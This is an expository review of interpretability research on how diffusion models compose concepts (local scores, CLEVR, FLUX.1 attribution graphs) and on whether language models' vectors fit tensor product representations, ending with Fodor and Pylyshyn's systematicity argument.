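For example, if a pixel's brightness is 0.9, the network's prediction is 0.5, and σ is 0.4, then the score at that pixel is (0.5 − 0.9)/0.4² = −2.5, so the pixel should get darker. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, takes a small step in the direction of the score, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

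### When the scores of separate conditions add up

Suppose a model can draw a cube on the left or a sphere on the right, and a researcher wants both. One method starts with the score without any condition, s(*x*), and adds the change that each condition makes:

s(x | c₁, …, cₖ) = s(x) + Σⱼ [s(x | cⱼ) − s(x)]

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the conditions are independent of one another once the image is known. This assumption is often reasonable for clean images. If an image clearly shows a red apple, neither the label "apple" nor the label "red" adds information about the other. In a very noisy image, learning that the object is an apple makes red more likely. The formula can therefore be exact for clean images but wrong at the noise levels where generation starts.

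The formula is exact at every noise level if each condition controls its own region of the image and the regions are independent. Each condition then changes the score only inside its region, so the changes cannot interfere. Noise does not link the regions because it is added to each pixel independently. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that adding scores works under assumptions of this kind. In its experiments with nine object locations, a set-up that clearly violated the assumptions failed to produce scenes with more objects.

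The order of the conditions does not affect the sum, as with a sum of two function vectors. Combining concepts this way means satisfying several conditions at once, not composing functions as in *g*(*f*(*x*)).

Even a correct formula needs accurate scores, and a network estimates them poorly for images unlike its training data. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) found in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* that when the desired combination lies outside the distributions being combined, these errors do more damage than approximations made during sampling. They conjecture that in some such cases no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently produce the right images.

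### Local conditional scores

A model that receives all the conditions together has no formula for combining them, so it has to learn how from its training images. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proposes that the models that succeed learn local conditional scores. The score at each pixel depends only on a limited set of other pixels, usually nearby ones, and on the part of the condition relevant to them. If the conditions request a cube and a sphere, for instance, the score around the cube depends on the surrounding pixels and the request for a cube, but not on the request for a sphere.

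Bradley proved that this pattern is equivalent to a particular structure in the images. If condition *j* controls a region *M*ⱼ, and the regions do not overlap, the structure is

p(x | c₁, …, cₖ) = p(x outside the regions) × Πⱼ p(x in Mⱼ | cⱼ)

The proof works in both directions:

1. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only one term of the sum contains any given pixel, so the score at that pixel depends only on that pixel's region and condition.
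2. Conversely, suppose the score in one region does not depend on the pixels in any other. The logarithm of the probability must then split into a separate term for each region. If each term also depends on only one condition, the probability is the product above.

A network with such scores could draw seven objects after training on three, because every neighbourhood in the new scene resembles one from training. Real objects overlap and cast shadows on each other, so the structure holds only approximately. Bradley also proved that the approximation improves as noise increases, which would allow a model to determine the number and positions of objects early and their interactions later.

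### Asking for more objects than training contained

Bradley tested the idea with CLEVR, a program that draws simple scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Three networks of the same design trained on the same scenes, with one to three objects each, and differed only in how they received the locations:

- With the full grid, a 16 × 16 grid over the image marks the location of every object.
- With the partial grid, only one randomly chosen object has a mark, although the others still appear in the image.
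- With the list, the coordinates of all the objects occupy random places in a list with ten slots.

Bradley then asked for more objects and used a separate network to count them in 1,024 images for each setting. A model passed at a given number if about half its images contained that many objects and at least 90% were missing no more than two. The table gives the highest number each model reached, including versions described below in which Bradley enforced locality. The counting network counted no higher than ten.

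| Objects in training scenes | Full grid | Partial grid | List | Partial grid, locality enforced | List, locality enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | – |

The failure with the partial grid is unsurprising, since that model never received two marks at once. The comparison between the full grid and the list is more informative, because both give the location of every object. The grid probably helps because each mark lies over the part of the image it describes, whereas the network has to map each list entry to a region.

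To see what the scores depended on, Bradley asked each model for four objects, removed one location at a time, and measured how much the scores changed at various pixels. At high noise, the full-grid model's score near each requested object depended mainly on that object's own location. In the other two models, it depended on several distant locations or on none. The list model's score also depended on distant pixels. At low noise, the requested locations had little effect in any of the three models, which mostly removed noise from each area using the pixels around it. Success therefore depended on the early steps, which determine where each object goes.

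Across seven models, each examined at three points in training, those whose output depended more locally on the condition also generalised to more objects. To test whether locality can cause better generalisation, Bradley changed the partial-grid model to process the image in overlapping patches. To clean up one cell, the network received only the surrounding block of 5 × 5 cells, the marks inside that block and the block's position in the image. With the same training scenes and partial labels, the limit rose from two objects to nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole image, the failure returned, so the restricted view caused the improvement.

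The enforced models were less precise than the table suggests. When prompted for nine objects, the partial-grid version drew exactly nine in 34% of its images and ten in 31%. The list version drew nine or more in only 43% of its images and often put them in the wrong places. The experiment shows that locality is enough to produce many more objects, but it builds in a solution that suits this task. It does not show that all models that generalise do so for the same reason.

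### Preliminary evidence from SDXL

Text prompts rarely divide an image into regions so neatly. "Watercolour", for example, affects every pixel. Bradley's theory covers such cases if the model has internal features that separate style from content, because the scores could then be local in those features instead of in pixels.

Bradley looked for both kinds of locality in SDXL, an open-weight text-to-image model. With a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right, the score depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But removing a word affected different parts of the image almost equally, so "dog" did not act mainly on the left. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places.

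Bradley tested SDXL's internal features with 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. At high noise, the changes that two prompts made to the model's internal state had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. This suggests some separation, but the theory predicts a similarity of zero for concepts that the model handles independently. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network and 1.42 in the finished pixels, so the internal features were at most slightly better separated than the pixels. Bradley describes the SDXL results as only suggestive.

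SDXL's training data is not public, so it is also hard to know which combinations are new to it. Bradley therefore examined a model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images. One caption described a mural of a cat eating sushi, so that combination was not new. No caption described a cow jumping over a candlestick, but the model still produced some plausible pictures of one. The model's internal features showed a similar degree of separation.

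### The order in which small models learn concepts

Earlier experiments had tracked how such combinations develop during training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used objects that varied in shape, colour and size, with two options for each. They trained a diffusion model on large red circles and three other kinds of object, each differing from the large red circle in one property. A small blue triangle differs from the large red circle in all three properties, so it is two changes away from the nearest training example.

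The model learned rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the data but drew nearly everything in red until the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it began to produce blue in combinations that differed from the training examples in one attribute. Small blue triangles appeared only around the fortieth pass. The model had learned shape and size long before, so the delay came from learning colour.

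Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden appearance with a simple formula. If a model has a probability *p* of learning each of *n* separate abilities at every step, and never forgets them, the probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.1 of learning each of three abilities at each step, it has a 65% chance of having any particular one after 10 steps, but only a 28% chance of having all three. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 88%. The rise in performance was sudden partly because Okawa and colleagues measured it by multiplying the accuracies for shape, colour and size. An average of the three rose much more smoothly.

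The model sometimes failed to combine concepts even after learning each one. When the only small objects in training were blue triangles, it drew small triangles even when prompted for small circles. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct this, and adding small circles to the training data made the model lose the ability to draw other combinations.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a model can represent a new combination of concepts before ordinary prompts can get the model to produce it. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When they strengthened the "blue" component inside the model, or exaggerated the colour value in the prompt, all five runs succeeded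 from about 6,000 steps.

These interventions supply extra information about the colour, so their success alone would be weak evidence of a hidden ability. However, they did not work before about 6,000 steps, and two different methods began to work at the same point in every run. Park and colleagues also took the part of a fully trained model that processes the condition and put it into earlier versions of the same model, which worked from about the same point. The later phase of training therefore seems to connect the prompt to concepts that the model can already combine.

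Models learned a concept sooner when it changed the pixels more. They learned colour sooner when the two colours differed more, and size sooner when the sizes differed more. Labels also affected what the models learned. As Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from more of the training prompts for red triangles, requests for a blue triangle produced purple and eventually red ones, because the models had learned red as part of the meaning of "triangle".

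*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that models did better on held-out combinations of concepts when they had seen more distinct combinations in training, and that this mattered more than the total number of images. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), longer training did not improve performance on new combinations. Giving the model a condition encoder that already separated the concepts helped only slightly, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how the diffusion model itself binds and recombines them.

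### A diffusion model that adds letters

Drawing a small blue circle requires meeting three conditions at once, but other tasks require computing one result before another. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a small diffusion transformer to add numbers represented by images of letters. The letters A to W stand for 0 to 22, and the sums are modulo 23. Given images of C (2) and F (5), the model has to draw H (7). The researchers held out 10% of the pairs, in both orders, so the model could not succeed just by reversing a sum it had seen.

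They began with a single fixed image for each letter. The model memorised the training pairs and much later generalised to nearly all the others, as in other cases of grokking. Its internal activity fitted the Fourier algorithm that earlier networks used for modular addition:

1. The attention weights and the vectors that attention copies both vary as waves in the input numbers, mainly at four of the possible frequencies.
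2. Attention multiplies its weights by these vectors, which produces terms such as cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. At the entrance to the MLP layer, these products appear in the combinations needed for cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The trigonometric identities explained 87% to 96% of the variation along the directions that Kim and colleagues associated with the correct image.

The match comes from reading the activations, so it shows that the model represents the sum in this form, but not that the model uses this representation to draw the letter. A direct test would be to replace the waves for one sum with those for another and check whether the model draws the letter for the new sum.

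The original design failed with 256 different images of each letter, even when the researchers made it wider. After they added an MLP layer before the attention layer, it reached 94% accuracy on held-out pairs. The added layer grouped different drawings of the same letter, which gave attention a cleaner input. The model therefore seems to recognise the letters before adding them, much as the network in *Assign and Add* fetched a variable's value before using it.

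Adding and drawing also happened at different times. Kim and colleagues interrupted the 50-step generation process, inserted a noisy image of a wrong letter, and let the model continue. When they inserted it early, the model could still replace the wrong letter with the right one. From step 20 on, it never did and only removed the noise from the wrong letter. The wave pattern inside the model broke down at about the same time. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the point at which the pattern broke down fastest explained 84% of the variation in when the model stopped correcting the letter.

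This division probably comes from training. At low noise, the content of the clean image is already visible in the noisy one, so the model can predict the clean image without adding anything. Composition may be confined to the early steps because only those steps, where noise is high, require it.

### Tracing concepts through FLUX.1

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied attribution graphs, the method that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude, to FLUX.1 schnell, a large image generator from Black Forest Labs. The model produces an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks process text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention, and its other 38 blocks process them together.

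Mazur and colleagues trained substitutes for the MLP layers in the first 16 blocks. Each substitute has about 49,000 features, few of them active at once. With the attention pattern held fixed, the input to a later feature is a sum:

input to the target = constant + Σᵢ (activity of feature i × its weight) + other inputs + errors

To test a graph, the researchers multiplied the activity of selected features by a number, which could be negative, and looked at the finished image. In most of the main experiments, people judged the images without knowing what had been changed.

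Across 20 examples, text accounted for an average of 89.9% of the contributions in the first step and 5.4% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two never did. In the CLEVR and letter experiments, the condition also mattered mainly at high noise.

When the prompt described a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, the graph for a "red" image feature included a "left" feature from the text. When the prompt swapped the objects' positions, the graph included a "right" feature instead. The text stream therefore carried information about where each object belonged. Multiplying the "right" feature by 10 and the "left" feature by −10 put the red object on the right side in 85% of images. The opposite change had no effect on 97.5% of images, as expected when the red object is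 already on the left.

This shows that the features control position, but it is not a clean test of binding. In the published example, the intervention put both objects on the right instead of swapping their positions. It also worked only within a narrow range of factors. A factor of 3 had almost no effect, and 30 damaged most images beyond recognition.

Experiments on smaller models suggest the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors, may do part of this binding. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained models to draw two objects in a given arrangement. When random vectors represented the words, one attention head read the spatial relation and another read the objects' properties. When the vectors came from T5, a pretrained text encoder that FLUX.1 also uses, the model read both from a single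 token, where the encoder had already combined them. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also finds that the meaning of a prompt does not stay only in the tokens for the words that express it. An analysis of the token "left" alone could therefore miss where the relation is encoded.

Mazur and colleagues traced a feature for watercolour to five simpler ones, including pastel colours, light haze, steam and bright mixtures of colour. None concerned the object in the picture. Strengthening or weakening all five together changed the style of a painting of a cat but left the cat recognisable. This fits Bradley's idea that style and content can be separate inside a model, although the researchers showed only a few examples and did not have them judged blind.

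**Composition of meanings.** When a diffusion model was prompted for a baseball bat, some text features responded to the words "baseball bat" and others to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the related features left a plain stick in 87.5% of images. Suppressing the features for the bat itself left a stick in 27.1%, and more often replaced or removed the object. These figures depend on who rates the images. A vision-language model rating the same images put the first figure at only 37.5%, though still above the second.

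Combining concepts can also require the model to override a familiar association. FLUX.1 often draws a white stop sign in red, and the graph shows text features for "stop sign" adding to red while features for "white" work against it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red image feature together with three text features and compared several ways of choosing the three, using eight prompts with unusual colours:

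| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red image feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With three text features that are often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three text features chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects, but that gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points when the vision-language model judged the images.

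Some concepts are present in the text stream but have little effect on the picture. For "a room without a cat", the model had active features for emptiness, but strengthening them only raised the share of images without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Strengthening number features changed how many objects appeared, but imprecisely. Prompts for five objects produced an average of 5.31. Strengthening "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and strengthening "seven" raised it to 8.05, but strengthening "five" also raised it, to 6.44, which is further from the right answer. The features seem to represent "more" and "fewer" better than exact numbers.

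### Open tests in large text-to-image models

Each of these studies covers only part of how a prompt becomes an image. *DreamReader* (2026) notes that interpretability research on diffusion models often examines isolated components rather than the whole system. *DifFRACT* leaves out the last 38 blocks of FLUX.1. It also holds attention fixed, so its graphs do not explain why the model attends where it does. On average, identified features accounted for only 46% of the input to an image feature.

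No one has yet run an equivalent of the locality experiment in a large model with free-form prompts. Researchers would first have to find internal features that separate, say, animals from styles, and then restrict which words can affect each group of features. If Bradley's explanation extends to such models, the restriction should improve new combinations more than familiar ones. Researchers would need a model with public training data to tell which combinations are new.

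Researchers could test binding with the prompts "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", which contain the same words. During the early steps, they would copy only the information that links colours to shapes from one run into the other. If the model represents this link separately, the colours should change places while the shapes and their positions stay the same. If both objects turn the same colour, the copied part probably carries a colour rather than a binding.

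## Fitting roles and fillers to a network's vectors

Most of the experiments so far tested for one link at a time, such as that between Ann and the pie. A more ambitious hypothesis gives a formula for a whole internal vector that encodes every item and its place. The formula has to solve the binding problem even when one vector holds a complete sentence, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" must get different vectors. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying vectors before adding them.

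### Multiplying fillers by roles

A role is a position in a structure, such as subject, and a filler is the item that occupies it, such as "cats". Each has its own vector. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of all the products of an entry of *f* with an entry of *r*. A tensor product representation adds up these tables:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

This example uses two-dimensional vectors and leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Let cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). In the table below, semicolons separate matrix rows.

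| Sentence | Subject's product | Object's product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [1 0; 2 0] | [3 3; 1 1] | [4 3; 3 1] |
| Dogs chase cats | [3 0; 1 0] | [1 1; 2 2] | [4 1; 3 2] |

The sums differ, although the word vectors alone add up to (4, 3) in both cases. To recover the subject, multiply the sum by a vector *u* that gives 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here u = (1, −1):

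[4 3; 3 1] u = (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is cats

[4 1; 3 2] u = (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), which is dogs

This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so adding a verb role would require a third dimension. With too many roles, the result includes traces of other fillers, but this error grows gradually, as Smolensky explains in an earlier conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*.

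Smolensky designed these representations by hand because learning methods at the time seemed too weak to produce them. He added that if networks learned to represent language, researchers would still need this kind of analysis to explain how.

### The DISCOVER procedure

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at tensor products without anyone building them in. Their method is called DISCOVER. Their first example is a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, trained to reverse lists such as "Q M Z". Its encoder packs the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes "Z M Q" from that vector. The procedure has three steps:

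1. Choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every letter.
2. Keep the network fixed and fit the formula E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b to its vectors. The fit adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix *W* and the constant vector *b* until *E* is as close as possible to the encoder's output.
3. Give *E* to the network's own decoder in place of the real vector, and count how often the whole output is still correct.

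*W* and *b* allow for the fact that a network may stretch, rotate or shift the tensor products, or squeeze them into fewer numbers. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, shown here for the list "Q M Z C":

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| From both ends | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st |
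| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten training runs. Positions counted from the right worked nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. Positions counted from the left worked poorly.

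The formula could easily have failed, because it is much more restrictive than a neural network. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for "V M Z" has to equal the vector for "Q M Z" minus the one for "Q S" plus the one for "V S". Few of the ways a network could encode lists would satisfy every equation of this kind.

The researchers then extended the test to four architectures, each trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists: recurrent networks, networks made only of MLP layers, standard transformers, and transformers whose decoder could read only one of the encoder's vectors. That restriction matters because a standard transformer can keep each letter in a separate vector, so it may never need to combine several. With positions counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was 97.3% for the restricted transformer that reversed lists and above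 99% for the other 11 combinations of architecture and task.

Two comparisons suggest that the fits reflect the networks' structure rather than the formula's flexibility. The neighbour scheme did worse than the two-ended scheme in every case, even though it has 729 roles and the two-ended scheme has only 21. The scheme without order failed on all three tasks, but it worked reasonably well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task that does not depend on the letters' original order.

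### Sentences packed into a full stop

Language models do not normally produce one vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the final full stop, the first position from which a model can attend to the whole sentence. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from this vector alone.

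For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", a fit with three roles (subject, verb and object) let the decoder reproduce every sentence. For lists of three to five nouns, a fit that used each noun's position from both ends of the list worked about as well as the model's own vectors.

In more varied sentences, with relative clauses or passives, linear position fitted much better than syntactic role. The researchers suspected this was because their decoder had learned to write words in order. They trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead, but linear position still fitted better. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order.

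These decoders often did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy on the varied sentences rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the formula only approximately and that the fit removes the noise. But the formula also receives the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the model's vector has lost. A successful substitution therefore shows that the fitted vector contains what the decoder needs, but the model's own vector may contain less.

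A network's behaviour can also survive when the fitted vectors match its own only loosely. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted tensor products to the vectors for simple subject-verb-object sentences. The fits explained over 90% of the variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but for the full-stop vectors of three ordinary language models, Zhang and McCoy report only that the figure was above 60%. Much of the content of these full-stop vectors may therefore be unrelated to the fitted roles and fillers.

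### Replacing GPT-OSS's own vectors

The full-stop experiments relied on a decoder trained for the purpose, so they do not show that a language model itself uses the structure. To address this, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the vectors for the problem with fitted ones at every token and in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then had to write the answer.

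In the best role scheme, each token's vector also describes the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain three role-filler pairs, one each for "The", "spy" and "helped". Each role combines the grammatical position of the earlier word with that of the current one. With this scheme, average accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest gap on arithmetic. Schemes in which a vector describes only its own token did worse.

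The best scheme had more roles than its closest rival in five of the six tasks, which may have improved its fit. On syllogisms it had fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956) and still fitted better.

The researchers had to supply all these roles themselves, including separate ones for negated digits and for the elements of each list in a program. A successful fit therefore confirms a hypothesis about a familiar task. It would be much harder to get one for ordinary text, where nobody knows the right roles in advance. The formula for an arithmetic problem has a term for every token but none for an intermediate value such as −6 × 3 = −18. It describes how GPT-OSS represents the problem, but the model probably still does much of the calculation when it writes the answer.

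### Constituent surgery

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, researchers should be able to change one pair and leave the rest alone. This is constituent surgery:

E_new = E − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

Here *E* is the network's real vector, and only the correction comes from the fit. In the two-dimensional example, let birds = (2, 5). Replacing "cats" with "birds" as the subject of "cats chase dogs" changes the matrix from [4 3; 3 1] to [5 3; 6 1]. Unbinding the subject then gives (2, 5), and the object is still "dogs". An edit of this kind can change every number in a real network's vector, so it does not require a pair to have its own neurons.

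McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, 100 times each. On average, 90.3% of the edits produced the predicted output. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

They could also move an item by changing its role. After they did this to "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS answered as if the economists were polite. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98.0% of attempts, moving a relative clause in 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. Some of the relative clauses also required the model to change a verb from singular to plural.

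Editing only the word's own token was nearly as effective for replacing a filler, but much less effective for changing a role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word's own token and to spread information about its role over later tokens.

Surgery provides causal evidence that substitution alone cannot, because it changes only the pair under test and keeps the rest of the real vector. But it does not show how the network made the vector. Standard transformers have no component that computes tensor products of this kind, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that these models compute them. Other proposed ways of binding by multiplication are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit cannot distinguish between them.

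### Word order or sentence structure

Since linear position fitted the full stops best, the edits that moved adjectives might only have changed their place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as

The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.

The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, they moved "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian", which takes it from fifth to eighth place. In the first sentence, the adjective starts in a phrase attached to the subject and ends up in the object. In the second, it starts in the object and ends up in a phrase attached to the object. If the edits concern only word order, the correction calculated for one sentence should also work on the other.

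When the correction matched the sentence's structure, it worked 94% to 100% of the time. With prepositional phrases, as in these examples, mismatched corrections worked at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, they worked 4% to 61% of the time in the present-tense task and 0% to 53% in the passive task, so the two kinds of position are less cleanly separated there.

GPT-OSS therefore uses syntactic roles when it transforms a sentence, even though its vector at a full stop mostly records linear order. The information about roles may be at other tokens. The tasks may also matter, since a model has to find the subject and object to form a passive, but only had to read the sentence in the full-stop experiment.

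### Pairs missing from the fit

A formula with roles and fillers can still act as a lookup table. If the role and filler vectors have enough dimensions, *W* can store a separate, arbitrary vector for "cats as subject", another for "cats as object", and so on. The formula would then work for every pair used in the fitting, without any shared representation of "cats" or "subject".

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs from the fit, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If an input has *n* withheld pairs, a fit without systematic binding could still place all the familiar items correctly, leaving *n* items for *n* empty places. The order of those items would be a guess with a 1/*n*! chance of being right, which is 50% for two pairs, 17% for three and 4% for four. For one pair the chance is 100%, so the test is informative only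 when an input has at least two withheld pairs.

The fits clearly beat this baseline for the middle layers of all seven language models and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, all except arithmetic. On average, they also did so for every list network except the standard transformer trained to interleave letters.

The researchers checked the test on two networks whose encoders they had built. One encoder used tensor products, and the other gave each role-filler pair an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER fitted both networks when its training data included every pair, but it generalized to withheld pairs only in the first. Good results on pairs from the training data are therefore weak evidence of systematic binding.

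The test also depends on a penalty that discourages the fit from using unnecessary dimensions. In three language models, the penalty raised accuracy from zero to between 86% and 90% on the withheld pairs used to tune it. McCoy and colleagues measured the final results on other withheld pairs that they had not used for tuning.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found shared parts in a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had read its internal record of the board with 192 separate directions, one for every combination of 64 squares and three states: empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's. Lee and colleagues treated squares as roles and states as fillers. Their probe turns the internal vector into a matrix *B* and scores state *c* on square *s* as

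score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The smaller probe reached the same 99% accuracy as the separate probes, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Changing a square's state through this probe also changed the model's predicted legal moves almost without error. Edits using the separate probes' directions worked equally well, so the editing results are not evidence for either description over the other. The evidence for shared structure is that the smaller probe works with fewer parameters, and that those parameters closely reproduce the separate probes' directions.

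Zhang and McCoy derive several standard tools from a single fit. For example, a linear probe for the subject is the unbinding step written as one matrix. Probes they calculated from the fit, without training, were about as accurate as trained ones.

### Homomorphism error and new combinations

The networks had been trained on the pairs withheld from the fit. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks with regular vectors for familiar combinations may still fail on unfamiliar ones. In earlier work they cite, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

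An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to measure the connection between regular vectors and success on new combinations. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves how parts combine. If Φ(*e*) is the network's vector for an expression *e*, and ∘ joins two expressions, their measure is

homomorphism error = average distance between Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) and Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)

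The researchers fit the operation ⋆ to the vectors. A low error means that this one operation can predict the vector for a whole expression from the vectors for its parts. Unlike DISCOVER, the measure does not require a list of roles.

An and Du trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice then look", whose correct output is "jump jump look", and tested them on longer commands. Inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands lowered average accuracy from about 47% to 42%. Over the same range, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve relating accuracy to this error explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. The meaningless words could have caused both changes independently, so An and Du also trained networks with a penalty on the error. Accuracy on the longer commands improved (p = 0.023).

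These results are hard to interpret because An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors at "jump" and "twice". In the penalised training, the rule receives both vectors, so a weighted sum can reproduce their average exactly, whatever the network has learned. A low error may therefore be weak evidence that the network combines meanings systematically, and the penalty could have helped in some other way, such as by keeping the vectors small.

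A stricter test could combine the two approaches. Researchers would train a network on sentences in which "hedgehog" is never the object, fit roles and fillers to its vectors for those sentences, and use the formula to predict the vector for a sentence in which "hedgehog" is the object. If the network gets that sentence wrong because it builds the wrong vector, substituting the predicted one should correct its answer. If the answer stays wrong, the problem is more likely to be in the later layers that use the vector.

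## Judging whether the findings show classical constituent structure

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that human thought depends on "classical" structure and that neural networks can at best show how a brain implements it. They were writing about the small networks of the 1980s, then called connectionist models, but researchers still use their argument to judge what networks lack.

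A classical system meets two conditions. Its complex representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Its operations also respond to that structure. For example, a machine might write "P" whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. This rule takes it from "A and B" to "A", and works the same way when the parts are much longer expressions. A network could also get from "A and B" to "A" by having a unit labelled "A and B" activate another labelled "A". But the first unit has no parts corresponding to those in its label, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

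### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. More generally, a mind that can represent *aRb*, where *a* stands in the relation *R* to *b*, can also represent *bRa*. They call this systematicity.
2. This is not an accident. Nobody has a "punctate" mind, made up of a few dozen unrelated thoughts, and a theory of the mind should explain why.
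3. A classical system explains it because both thoughts consist of the same parts, and the rule that builds one also builds the other.
4. A network can have a state for *aRb* and none for *bRa*. Nothing in its architecture guarantees that the two come together.
5. The mind is therefore classical, and any network in the brain only implements the classical system.

"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares language ability without constituent structure to memorising a phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say the first can always say the second.

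Correct behaviour alone does not answer the argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of all four is probably the simplest way to store the language, and a speaker who used the list would never make a mistake. But the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four, since a list of three would be just as easy to store.

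### Whether the parts must be literally present

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argued that Smolensky's tensor products do not give networks classical constituents. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is tokened, meaning that it physically occurs, whenever the other is. For example, "A" meets this condition for "A and B" because writing "A and B" always includes writing "A".

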